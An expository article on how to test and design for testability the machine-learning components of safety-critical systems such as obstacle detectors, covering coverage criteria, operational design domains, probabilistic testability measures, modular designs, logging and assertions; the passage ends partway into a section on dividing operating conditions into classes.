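# Testability by Design for Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

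## Learned components and the problem of testing them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Standard examples are flight controls, railway signalling, radiotherapy machines and reactor shutdown systems. Engineers have become very good at building them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the consensus report of a US expert committee, cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

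A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour is fitted to data by machine learning rather than written as rules by engineers. It is usually a neural network that engineers train in advance and then freeze, which is the main focus of a 2024 NASA report on assuring learned components in aircraft. The network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network labelled examples, such as a photograph labelled "pedestrian", measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error, so nobody chooses the individual weights. The training error rarely reaches zero, and even a network that makes no errors on its training data may fail on a new photograph.

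Engineers accept learned components because the alternative is often no component at all. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives as the first reason for using machine learning that some functions are impossible to program. Recognising an obstacle in a camera image is one of them. It is then difficult to show that the component is safe enough to use, and much depends on its testability, which is roughly the chance that a test reveals a fault if there is one.

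### How engineers test conventional critical software

Verification checks that a component meets its specification, while validation checks that it is fit for its real use. A component can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, a brake controller can meet its specification and still be unfit for icy roads because the people who wrote the specification did not consider ice.

In civil aviation, software verification starts from written requirements. Engineers write tests for every requirement and record which tests belong to which requirement. They take the expected results from the requirements, never from the code's output. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that code can contain behaviour no requirement mentions, which these tests may never exercise. Engineers therefore also measure structural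 coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. For the most critical level of airborne software, the aviation guidance DO-178B and its successor DO-178C set a strict form of this measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

Three lines of code are enough to show how it works:

```
if obstacle_close or driver_brakes then
    apply_brakes;
end if;
```

The first line is a decision with two true-or-false inputs. The criterion's name calls such an input a "condition", though testers of learned components use that word for a feature of the environment, such as the weather. The weakest kind of coverage requires only that every statement run at least once, which a single test with a close obstacle achieves. A stricter kind requires the decision to come out both true and false. Two tests achieve this, one with only a close obstacle and one with neither input true, but both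 would still pass if the programmer had forgotten `driver_brakes`. Another pair, one test with both inputs true and one with both false, gives each input and the decision both values, but would still pass if the programmer had typed `and` instead of `or`.

MC/DC requires tests showing that each input can change the outcome on its own. Here that takes three tests: obstacle only, driver only, and neither. Going from "neither" to "obstacle only" changes one input and the brakes come on, which shows that the obstacle input affects the outcome. The same comparison works for the driver. If someone mistypes `and` instead of `or`, two of the three tests fail.

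MC/DC generally requires at least n+1 tests for a decision with n inputs, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in five avionics units from 1995. Nearly all of the about 20,000 expressions were short, but two had 36 inputs or more. Testing every combination of 36 inputs at a hundred tests per second would take almost 22 years, whereas 37 tests could be enough for MC/DC.

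The measure is most useful for exposing code that no stated requirement covers. Suppose a programmer left `or maintenance_mode` at the end of the first line. The requirements do not mention a maintenance mode, so the tests never switch it on, and all of them pass. The coverage analysis then flags `maintenance_mode` as an input that had no effect during the tests, and an engineer has to either find the missing requirement or delete the code.

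### Why the method does not carry over to neural networks

If a neural network computes `obstacle_close` from camera images, the three lines in the example still pass MC/DC with three tests, whether the network is excellent or cannot detect obstacles in fog. Engineers can also test the program that executes the network in the conventional way, but they cannot test the weights that way.

Learned components are hard to test, first, because their requirements are incomplete. Requirements for conventional aviation software are written as "shall" statements, each of which can be tested. For a learned component, the National Academies conclude, the specification is a set of training examples, since nobody can precisely define an image of a car in terms of pixels. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input either, so the specification always has gaps, and the network generalizes across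 them in ways nobody specified. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear, which no requirement had called for or prohibited.

Structural coverage is meant to catch unintended functions of this sort, but it fails here too. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Every image, even one of a blank wall, goes through essentially the same arithmetic, with no branches for conditions such as "if foggy" or "if the object is a child". In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace) observe that a single test case can therefore produce 100% coverage. Cofer's 2023 slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, list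 unintended behaviour, missing requirements and insufficient data among the problems that coverage of a network cannot detect. Researchers have proposed substitutes that count neuron activity, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that these track the properties a tester cares about, because a neuron lacks the clear meaning that a program variable has.

Learned components are also harder to repair than conventional code. When conventional code fails a test, an engineer can trace the failure to a line, correct it and rerun the tests that depend on it. A network's wrong answer can't be traced to a line in this way. The cause may lie in the architecture, the training method or some property of the data, and the National Academies describe it as hard to pinpoint. Engineers usually add examples and retrain the network. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the tests that the old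 version passed are weak evidence about the new one.

Formal methods can prove that a network's answer stays the same under certain small changes to the pixels, but they cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks. Verification is therefore "forced to rely on testing", as the committee puts it. Hayhurst and colleagues justified structural coverage partly on the ground that the statistical methods used for quality control of physical devices do not apply to software. For learned components, however, structural coverage is the method that fails, and testing has to rely much more on statistics.

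### Operating conditions, correct answers and uncertainty

Anyone testing a learned component has to specify the conditions under which the result should hold. Before testing begins, engineers write down the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions under which it is designed to work. A driver-assistance system's ODD might be freeways in daytime and good weather. The ODD limits a safety claim to those conditions, but someone or something has to detect when the vehicle leaves them. If a second learned component does this, it also makes errors.

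A test also needs an oracle, the person or program that decides whether the output was correct. For conventional software, the requirement defines the correct output. For an obstacle detector, the oracle is typically a person who has drawn a box around each object in each image, and people leave boxes out, place them badly or attach the wrong label. These mistakes can cause a correct output to fail the test or, worse, an incorrect one to pass.

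Some of the doubt about a component comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it. This is epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains even when the probabilities are known exactly. Bensalem and colleagues tie the distinction to a formula. They start from the network's generalisation error, which is the total probability, in real use, of all the inputs it gets wrong, and split it into three parts:

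generalisation error = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error

The estimation error is the gap between this network and the best network with the same architecture. The approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best classifier of any kind. Both are epistemic, and better training or a better design can shrink them. The Bayes error is aleatory and remains when the image does not settle the answer, as when two careful people label the same grey smudge differently. Training cannot remove this "irreducible" error, but better labelling or a better camera sometimes can, although no camera can capture what is hidden around a corner.

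This formula concerns what the network has failed to learn. The tester has a separate epistemic uncertainty, because a frozen network in a given ODD has a definite failure probability that the tester does not know. More tests reduce this uncertainty without changing the network's weights.

"Non-deterministic" and "unpredictable" also mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably. A component is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input and settings. It is unpredictable if its makers cannot tell in advance what it will do. A frozen network may give exactly the same output every time it receives the same input and still surprise the people who built it. The National Academies reproduce a well-known kind of example in which AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, but labels it an ostrich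 after a change to the pixels too small for a person to see. This can happen without any randomness in the network.

Bezzecchi and colleagues are right that the outputs of such models are not random. They also write that a model will respond consistently to similar inputs, but the ostrich example contradicts this, at least if "similar" means similar to the human eye. Repeating a test on a deterministic component adds nothing, but passing a test on one image doesn't guarantee that the component will pass on a similar-looking one.

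### The gap between two engineering cultures

The National Academies' committee reports that the best vision algorithm is 97.0% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

The comparison is rough because an ImageNet error is one wrong label on one photograph, whereas safety engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour or per use of a whole system. A moving car photographs the same obstacle many times, so one missed frame need not mean a collision, but misses tend to cluster because conditions such as fog persist from frame to frame. The 97.0% figure also dates from a 2019 paper, but a model with a tenth of the error rate would still miss the baseline by a factor of three million.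 These uncertainties seem far too small to undermine the committee's conclusion that engineers have to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the learned component will sometimes be wrong.

Its main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and the committee saw minimal interaction between them. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine learning has generally concentrated on average-case accuracy, while safety-critical work is concerned with the worst case. The committee's chair, George Pappas, added that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere.

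### An obstacle detector with 81 classes

A small example illustrates the difference between the average and worst case. A learned component receives images from a vehicle's front camera and reports whether there is an obstacle ahead. Its designers consider four environmental conditions, each with three values.

| Condition | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog |
| Light | day, dusk, night |
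| Lens | clean, wet, dirty |
| Obstacle contrast | low, medium, high |

Choosing one value from each row defines a class, the set of all situations that share those four values. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 classes. One of them is "fog, dusk, wet lens, low contrast", which contains an unlimited number of images, such as images of a pedestrian in a grey coat, a fallen branch or a stalled van.

In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD, Tesla's partial driving automation system, after four crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA later upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering nine incidents and an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. It is concerned that the system fails to detect that its vision has degraded and to warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a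 letter to Tesla dated July 2, describes this as a potential failure still under investigation. The crashes are a reason to test such conditions, but NHTSA has not yet determined their cause.

Suppose that the detector in the example works perfectly in 79 classes and misses every obstacle in the other two. If the test images are spread evenly over the classes, it scores 97.5%, slightly above the ImageNet figure. On images from ordinary driving it would probably score higher still, because fog at night with a dirty lens is rare. Despite these high scores, the vehicle will hit any obstacle in its path in those two classes.

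Checking one condition at a time does not solve this. Three tests can include every value in the table if the first test uses the first value from each row, the second uses the second value, and the third uses the third. Even if all three passed, 78 of the 81 classes would remain untested.

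## What testability means and how design can raise it

With only four conditions, the obstacle detector has 81 classes. Testers can run only a limited number of tests in each, so it matters how likely each test is to expose a fault. That likelihood depends on the component as well as the choice of tests. Depending on how engineers design the detector, its mistakes may be easy to provoke and diagnose during testing or may stay hidden until the vehicle is on the road.

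### Control, observation and a reliable oracle

A tester needs to control the conditions of a test, which software engineers call "controllability", observe what happens inside the component ("observability"), and have an oracle that judges the result correctly. According to *How Testable is Business Software?* (2020), Roy Freedman took the first two ideas from Rudolf Kalman's control theory. In that theory, an engineer can steer a controllable system into any desired state through its inputs and work out the state of an observable system from its outputs.

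Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian on a foggy evening. A tester who cannot recreate the same fog, light and grey coat cannot find out which of them caused the miss. If the tester sees only the final "no obstacle", they also cannot tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or a later step discarded the detection. And if the person who labelled the images also overlooked the pedestrian, the test counts as a pass. Testers of automated driving face all of these problems. A University of York article mentions the difficulty of reproducing field failures in the laboratory, establishing the system's state when it failed, and defining what counts as a pass.

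The oracle depends on the underlying requirement. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, calls for requirements that are testable in principle and that testers can develop a viable test programme for. A requirement to miss at most one pedestrian in a billion meets the first condition but not the second, because testers cannot stage billions of encounters with pedestrians.

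### Testability as a probability

Jeffrey Voas and Keith Miller quantified testability in the early 1990s. *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* defines it as the probability that tests will uncover faults if any exist, given a particular way of choosing the inputs. They base this definition on the chain of events that leads from a fault to a failure.

Suppose again that a programmer typed `and` instead of `or` in the braking code that began `if obstacle_close or driver_brakes`. To reveal the fault, a test has to run that line, and the line has to produce a wrong value, which it does not do when both inputs are true. The wrong value then has to reach the output. If a separate emergency routine applies the brakes anyway, the vehicle stops and the test passes despite the fault. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2022), in *An information theoretic notion of software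 testability*, call this failed error propagation.

Voas and Miller estimate each link by experiment. They count how often a given line runs on random inputs. Then they alter the line and count how often the stored values change. Last, they alter a stored value and count how often the output changes. If altering a line changes the stored values in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate for that link is 0.345. The experiments need no oracle, because they only compare the altered program with the original.

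A quicker indicator is the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. An operation that maps many inputs to few outputs discards information, which can include evidence of errors. For example, the remainder of a large number after division by ten is its last digit, so an error in any other digit leaves the remainder unchanged. A detector that reduces a million pixels to "obstacle" or "no obstacle" is an extreme case. Its output would be the same whether it responded to a pedestrian or to a shadow next to the pedestrian. Voas and Miller recommend that such modules return more of their internal state, although designers are usually advised to keep a module's workings hidden.

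Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, accept the general idea but correct the measure. Voas and his colleagues had calculated the probability that a faulty program *fails*, which differs from the probability that a tester *notices* the fault. A program can fail without anyone noticing, especially when an automated oracle has to judge thousands of tests. A tester can also notice a fault in a test whose output was correct. In the braking example, a tester who logs the value of the decision will see "false" next to a close obstacle, even though the emergency routine stopped the vehicle.

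Bertolino and Strigini therefore define testability as the probability that the oracle rejects a test, given that the program is faulty. The value depends on the program, on how the tester chooses inputs, and on what the oracle can observe. The change matters because the older measure can lead designers to make a system more dangerous.

### What a run of passed tests implies

Voas points out in *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric* that a lack of observed failures is weaker evidence that code is correct if faults can easily stay undetected. This suggests a strategy that Voas and Miller call a "squeeze play". Programmers write code in which any fault will cause frequent failures, and testers then run enough tests to make it unlikely that such a fault has survived.

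If a faulty program has probability h of failing any one test, and the tests are independent, it passes all T tests with probability (1−h)^T. Voas and colleagues subtracted this probability from 1 and called the result the confidence that the program is fault-free.

Bertolino and Strigini use an example to show why this confidence is not the probability that the program is fault-free. In their example, 200 of 10,000 programs are fault-free, and a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a series of tests. All 200 fault-free programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. The confidence is 95%, but only 29% of the programs that passed are fault-free.

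The calculation needs the share of programs that were fault-free to begin with, or, for a single program, the prior chance p that it is. Fault-free programs always pass, so they contribute p to the total that passes. Faulty programs that pass contribute (1−p)(1−h)^T. The chance that a program is fault-free after T passes is therefore

p / (p + (1−p)(1−h)^T)

With p = 0.02 and (1−h)^T = 0.05, this gives the 29% from the count.

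What matters for safety is how often the program will fail in use. Bertolino and Strigini consider the simple case in which the oracle is perfect and the tests resemble real use, so that a faulty program fails equally often in both. The expected failure probability is then h multiplied by the chance that the program is still faulty:

h × (1−p)(1−h)^T / (p + (1−p)(1−h)^T)

Raising h now has two opposite effects. Fewer faulty programs pass the tests, but those that do pass fail more often in use. Which effect is larger depends on p and T:

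| Prior chance of being fault-free (p) | Tests passed (T) | Failure chance if faulty (h) | Chance of still being faulty | Expected failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 27% | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.004% | 4 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.001 | 98.9% | 9.9 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 97.3% | 97 in 10,000 |

The squeeze play works very well for a program with an even chance of being perfect. With a tenfold increase in h, almost no faulty program can pass 1,000 tests, and the expected failure probability of a program that does pass them falls by a factor of about 600. For a program that is probably faulty and has passed only 100 tests, the same increase raises the expected failure probability about tenfold, because the program is still almost certainly faulty and now fails in nearly 1% of uses.

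As h grows, the expected failure probability rises to a single peak and then falls. Bertolino and Strigini also show that the peak lies between 1/(T+1) and 1/(pT+1). For p = 0.01 and T = 100, these bounds are about 0.01 and 0.5, and solving numerically puts the peak near h = 0.035. To get a lower expected failure probability than the original program with h = 0.001, a designer would have to raise h above about 0.087. More tests move the peak to a lower h, so with enough tests the squeeze play does reduce the expected failure probability, provided that p is not zero.

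For a learned component, p is practically zero. Bertolino and Strigini call a program faulty if it is wrong on even one input in its domain, and nobody has built an obstacle detector that is right on every possible image. At p = 0 the formula reduces to h, however many tests the component passes. Passed tests still have some value because the formula assumes that h is known. In practice the tester doesn't know h, and a long run of passes is evidence that it is small. But making a learned component more prone to failure, so that tests reveal its faults, only produces a component that fails more often.

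The numbers in the table are illustrative, and Bertolino and Strigini doubt that anyone can measure h well enough to use the formula on critical software. Deliberately altered lines are poor substitutes for the subtle faults that survive in mature programs, such as mismatches between modules. Two faults can also mask each other. Altering lines makes even less sense for a neural network, whose faults are not in particular lines. The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for calculating how safe one of them is.

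### Revealing faults without causing failures

The dangerous result came from assuming that a component fails equally often in tests and in use, but designers can make these rates differ. Let d be the chance that a test reveals a fault and f the chance that a faulty component fails in use. If d rises from 0.001 to 0.01 in the second case in the table while f stays at 0.001, the expected failure probability after 100 passed tests falls slightly, from 9.9 to 9.7 in 10,000, instead of rising tenfold.

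That is a tiny improvement, but for a component that certainly has faults, the main benefit of high testability is finding them. The chance that 100 tests reveal the fault rises from about 10% to 63%. If they do, engineers can retrain the component or restrict its use before it injures anyone.

Bertolino and Strigini name three ways to widen the gap between d and f. Designers can lower f by making the system tolerate internal errors. Testers can raise d by improving the oracle or its access to the internal state. They can also raise it by choosing inputs that trigger errors more often than ordinary use does.

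Computer chips are a model for raising testability by design. A chip has far fewer pins than internal memory elements, so a tester working only at the pins could neither set nor read most of its state. Designers therefore add "scan paths", extra wiring that links the memory elements into a chain during testing. The tester shifts in a pattern of ones and zeros, runs the chip for one step, then shifts out the new pattern and compares it with the correct one. This comparison reveals a defect even if it would never have affected an ordinary output, and the extra wiring is not meant to make the chip fail more often in use.

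The chip industry bases its method of verification on additions of this kind. According to *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review article, chip designers insert structures that let them verify each part separately and rely on it to keep working when they combine it with others. They then verify the combinations in a more abstract form, and repeat this at each higher level. The method has worked for systems with trillions of transistors, but the review concludes that nobody has yet adapted it effectively to AI-based systems.

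The main obstacle to testing a neural network's intermediate values is that nobody knows what they should be. Access is a lesser problem, because an engineer who has the weights can print every number the network computes without any special wiring. A chip designer can calculate what each memory element should contain after each step, but nobody can say what a given neuron should output for a foggy street. Chip tests also look for defined kinds of defect, such as a wire stuck at zero, and neural networks have no comparable list to start from. Bertolino and Strigini note that even for chips, the question remains of how likely faults outside these definitions are.

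### Modular and end-to-end designs

Designers of learned systems therefore have to create points where the internal values mean something. Sangwan, Badr and colleagues (2022) were early to treat this as a design problem, in *On the Testability of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. They sorted testing techniques by the level of the system at which they apply, and explored design tactics that use them. The design decision that most affects testing is probably whether to divide the system into modules.

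*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives a simple example of a divided system. One neural network finds edges in an image and passes them to a module that finds corners. Further modules assemble the corners into shapes, group the shapes into objects and name the objects, while a separate module estimates distance. Each module may be a black box, but outputs such as edges, shapes and distances mean something to a person, so an oracle can judge them.

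Testers can then feed the shape-finding module artificial corners whose correct shapes they know, and check its output. Once the modules work individually, testers connect two of them, then three, starting from both ends of the chain. Porter and colleagues advise against skipping the longer chains, because errors accumulate. If five modules each handled 99% of their inputs correctly and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 95% of the time. It could do worse, since a module that works on clean artificial corners may fail on the messy ones that the previous module produces.

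Intermediate outputs also help show whether a component passed its tests for a good reason, which no number of passes can establish. Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained where the edge of the road always comes with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb. The car may learn to look for the rise. It will then find the edge in every test on such roads but drive off a cliff, because a cliff has no rise. A tester who could see the height profile the car was using might predict this failure without testing at a cliff. Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, recommend "observability points" in the architecture so that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason".

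When a test fails, the same points help to locate the cause. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), another study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, discusses the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian at night in 2018. Early reports suggested that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian but had taken no evasive action. The study, written before investigators had finished, considers several explanations that would look identical from outside but need different repairs. The vehicle might have misclassified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or miscalculated the pedestrian's position. It might have predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger and left the response to the human driver, because its designers knew that such alarms were often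 false.

Dividing a system into modules has drawbacks. Porter and colleagues observe that a system whose parts exchange meaningful values is usually harder to optimise than one large network, and that the most transparent designs, made entirely of explicit rules, typically perform worse. Division also limits the information that later modules receive. If the shape module passes on only shapes, a later module cannot use the faint texture that would have distinguished a grey coat from fog. Readable outputs can also be hard to provide. Sparrow and colleagues warn that a machine's internal picture is typically nothing like a person's, and that the information most useful to a human doing the same task may differ from what the machine needs.

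An end-to-end design avoids these drawbacks by training a single network to control the steering and brakes directly from the camera image. The network can use any pattern in the image that helps. However, testers have no intermediate outputs to check, so they have to judge the system by what the vehicle does.

Testers can recover some view of what happens inside the network by measuring which parts of an image most affect the output, or by finding out which features activate a given layer. In 2020 Porter and colleagues described the second kind of analysis as extremely labour-intensive, with mixed success. It also needs many realistic, labelled inputs, which developers would rather use for training. Developers can also train the network to output the obstacles it detects alongside its steering command. Testers can check this output, but the steering may not depend on it, so a network could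 draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still steer towards the pedestrian.

An end-to-end network may well fail less often than a modular system, and so have a lower f. But its d is also lower, so testers know less about the failures that remain. In safety-critical use this is a bad tradeoff unless the improvement is large enough to show up in whole-vehicle tests, which provide most of the evidence about an end-to-end network. If the two systems differ only in rare classes, such as fog at night with a dirty lens, testers can examine the modular system by feeding inputs directly to its parts, but they will have little comparable evidence about the end-to-end network.

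### Recording internal states

Logging is the easiest way to raise d without changing f. Suppose the detector gives each possible obstacle a score between 0 and 1 and reports an obstacle if the score is above 0.50. If a pedestrian scores 0.51, the detector's output is correct and the test passes. With a log of the scores, the tester would see how close the detector came to a miss and would know to try slightly thicker fog.

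Porter and colleagues recommend building systems with infrastructure to record data about themselves, so that testers can also learn from exercises and ordinary operation. If the log contains the camera frames, the software version and the intermediate outputs, engineers can rerun a field failure as a test. Recording the surroundings as well as the model is useful because a fall in accuracy can come from a broken pipeline or from a change in the world, and the model's outputs alone may not show which. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations, found that teams capture signals from their data-processing and inference pipelines as well as information about the external environment.

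Recording takes storage, computing time and power, which are scarce in a small vehicle or aircraft. Inserting monitoring code also creates a different program, which Bertolino and Strigini warn may behave differently from the one in use. They suggest leaving the monitoring in place permanently, or using external equipment for small programs.

Commercial interests can also make a system hard to test. Porter and colleagues report that every programme they had encountered refused to share information about the system's decision-making with testers or to let anyone instrument the system, in order to protect its algorithms. A design that its developer understands can therefore be a black box to an independent tester. Porter and colleagues want the Defense Department to obtain rights to the software and its data, though they concede that it has tried and failed to do so before. A buyer has more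 leverage before signing the contract, which is a reason to make access a design requirement rather than negotiate it once testing begins.

### Inputs that a tester can set

*A survey on software testability* (2018) distinguishes two senses of controllability in the research literature. Environmental controllability is control over everything around the test that might affect it. Intrinsic controllability is the ability to give the component any input, and put it into any internal state, on demand. For a camera-based detector, intrinsic controllability is far easier to achieve. Testers can't arrange for fog at dusk on a particular day, but if the detector has an interface that accepts stored images, they can feed it a thousand foggy ones in a few minutes.

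A component is easiest to test when it has no memory. Nate Edwards wrote in 1975 that testing becomes much less difficult if a module's function does not depend on where its input comes from, where its output goes or how it was used before. A detector that judges each image separately meets this description. If a detector tracks objects from frame to frame, its output also depends on earlier frames, so engineers have to test it with whole sequences or provide a way to set its memory directly. Removing the memory would simplify testing but make the detector worse, because a pedestrian who is hidden in one frame may have been clearly visible in the previous one.

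Stored inputs also have to match those the system receives in use. Neural networks can be sensitive to differences in format and resolution between sensors, so Porter and colleagues advise testers to use recordings from the system's own type of sensor. Recordings don't work when the system's actions affect what it sees. For example, a drone that cannot identify an object may fly around it for a better view, and no earlier recording will contain that view. Testers then need a simulator or a real flight.

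### Built-in assertions

An assertion is a statement in the code that checks, while the program runs, a condition that should always be true. Programmers have long used assertions in conventional software. For the obstacle detector, one assertion might check that a stationary van does not vanish between two frames, and another that no pedestrian moves at 200 kilometres per hour. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes basing validation on physical facts like these, such as the fact that objects cannot float or disappear.

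Assertions partly make up for the lack of an oracle. A tester with a million unlabelled road images cannot know the correct answer for each, but can count how often the detector contradicts itself. A contradiction can reveal an error even if the vehicle behaved correctly. But assertions check only conditions that every correct output should satisfy, so they don't catch a detector that misses the van in every frame, because its outputs are consistent. They can also raise false alarms, such as when a bus drives in front of the van and hides it.

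Developers often switch assertions off in the final product to make it run faster. Bertolino and Strigini object that the released program is then one that nobody has tested, and they recommend leaving assertions on in critical applications. If this would make the program too slow, testers can run it with and without assertions on the same inputs and investigate any difference. An assertion that stays on can also trigger a safe response in operation, which makes it a simple runtime monitor.

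N-version programming takes the idea further by adding redundancy. Separate teams write, say, three versions of a program from the same specification, and a voter outputs the majority answer. If one version is wrong, the tester sees the disagreement but the user still gets the correct answer. This both raises d and lowers f, but it requires building the program three times.

The benefit is less certain with learned components. Sparrow and colleagues expect machines with the same design and training to have identical failure modes. Three detectors trained on the same photographs may all miss a pedestrian in fog, and the voter would report full agreement that the road is clear. Using different training data or sensors, such as radar alongside the camera, should make shared errors less common, but it costs more than training the same network three times.

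### Frozen weights and repeatable inference

Bertolino and Strigini count only the tests that begin after the last change to the program, since nobody can be certain that a repair improved it. If a component keeps learning in use, its last change is always recent, so few tests ever count. Freezing the weights keeps the component the same, so its test results continue to apply. However, the detector then cannot adapt to something new, such as an unfamiliar type of scooter, until engineers release and test another version. For systems that learn in the field, Sparrow and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system learns but does not act on what it has learned until someone has examined it.

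Repeatable inference means that the frozen component is deterministic. If it is not, a tester may be unable to reproduce a failure, and cannot tell whether a repair worked or the component passed the second time by chance. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, include non-repeatable tests among the problems that arise when engineers apply the usual vehicle software development process to full autonomy. Bertolino and Strigini count a non-deterministic program as correct on an input only if it is always correct on that input, so passing a test once does not show that the program is correct even on the input tested. Designers can make inference more repeatable by fixing random seeds and recording the order and timing of events, though exact repeatability may slow the component down.

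### Narrower operating conditions

All these measures are meant to get more information out of each test. Engineers can also reduce the number of situations the tests must cover. If the detector's operational design domain excludes fog and night, weather and light have two values each instead of three, and the number of classes falls from 81 to 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36. With 8,100 tests, each class then gets 225 instead of 100. A fault in one of the remaining classes is more likely to show up, although the exclusion doesn't make the detector fail more often in them.

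The drawback is that the vehicle has to stop or hand over control whenever fog arrives. Porter and colleagues propose recovering the lost capability gradually, and compare the process to training medical residents. The developer first deploys the least risky function, under supervision. During real operation, the system also records what it would have done with the riskier functions, without doing it. Testers compare these decisions with what turned out to be right and extend the system's permissions step by step. The method produces realistic evidence at low risk, but slowly, and it cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a manoeuvre the vehicle never made.

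Narrowing the conditions also requires defining them precisely. A rule against driving in fog is of little use to a tester until someone specifies the camera visibility below which haze counts as fog.

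## Describing the operating conditions and dividing them into classes

If an ODD is described only by a phrase like "freeways in daytime and good weather", testers cannot measure how much of it their tests have covered. Engineers therefore turn the ODD into a test model by listing the conditions, choosing a finite set of values for each, and ruling out combinations that cannot occur. The obstacle detector's table is a small test model with no combinations ruled out, so all 81 classes remain.

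### Trees, ontologies and file formats

In 1993, Klaus Grimm and Matthias Grochtmann introduced the classification tree method, a graphical way to build such a model. The tester draws one branch for each condition (a "classification") and ends it in that condition's values ("classes"). Each row of the grid below the tree is a test with only one mark under each condition, so a condition's values must not overlap. The values in the detector's table do overlap, because a lens can be wet and dirty at once. A tester would have to add "wet and dirty" as a fourth value or split the condition in two.

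Branches can divide further, so "fog" can split into thin and dense without creating a meaningless class like "dense clear weather". But the method has no rule for which conditions belong in the tree, and new users tend to include too many.

A tree lists what can vary, but not how one condition affects another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the list of parameters and their ranges the taxonomy, and the relations between them the ontology. For example, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. For the detector, engineers can record that rain wets an exposed lens, and software can then work out that rain never occurs with a clean lens. Engineers can also attach probabilities to the relations, which helps them estimate failure rates.

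Two standards help companies to describe road ODDs in the same way. ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023) provides a taxonomy and a high-level format for definitions. It grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883, which BSI (2025) has since rewritten as a guide to the ISO standard. OpenODD provides a machine-readable format. ASAM (2025), an industry association for automotive standards, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025, with contributors including Volkswagen, Bosch and Britain's Met Office. An OpenODD description uses rules to include or exclude particular conditions. Engineers can write it as a structured text file, a spreadsheet or code in a scenario language, and translate between these forms.

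In a simplified notation, which is not OpenODD's exact syntax, the detector's test model might look like this:

```
weather:     clear, rain, fog
light:       day, dusk, night
lens:        clean, wet, dirty
contrast:    low, medium, high

exclude:     fog at night
impossible:  rain with a clean lens
```

Each of the last two lines removes nine classes, which leaves 63. One excludes fog at night, which will still happen, so the vehicle has to notice it and stop. The other excludes rain with a clean lens, and if the engineer is right that this cannot happen, the vehicle needs no such response. If someone later moves the camera behind a wiped windscreen, the combination becomes possible and the model lacks nine classes it should include.

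Weather and light fit into a taxonomy of the road environment. A tester who only copied conditions from such a taxonomy could easily leave out the lens, which is part of the vehicle, and contrast, which is a relation between an obstacle and its background.

### Cutting 55 million combinations to 76,416

Many conditions are continuous quantities, which engineers have to divide into ranges, or bins. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The example has 100 bins for the height difference between the aircraft, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the seconds left until their closest approach. With nine possible previous advisories, this makes about 55 million combinations.

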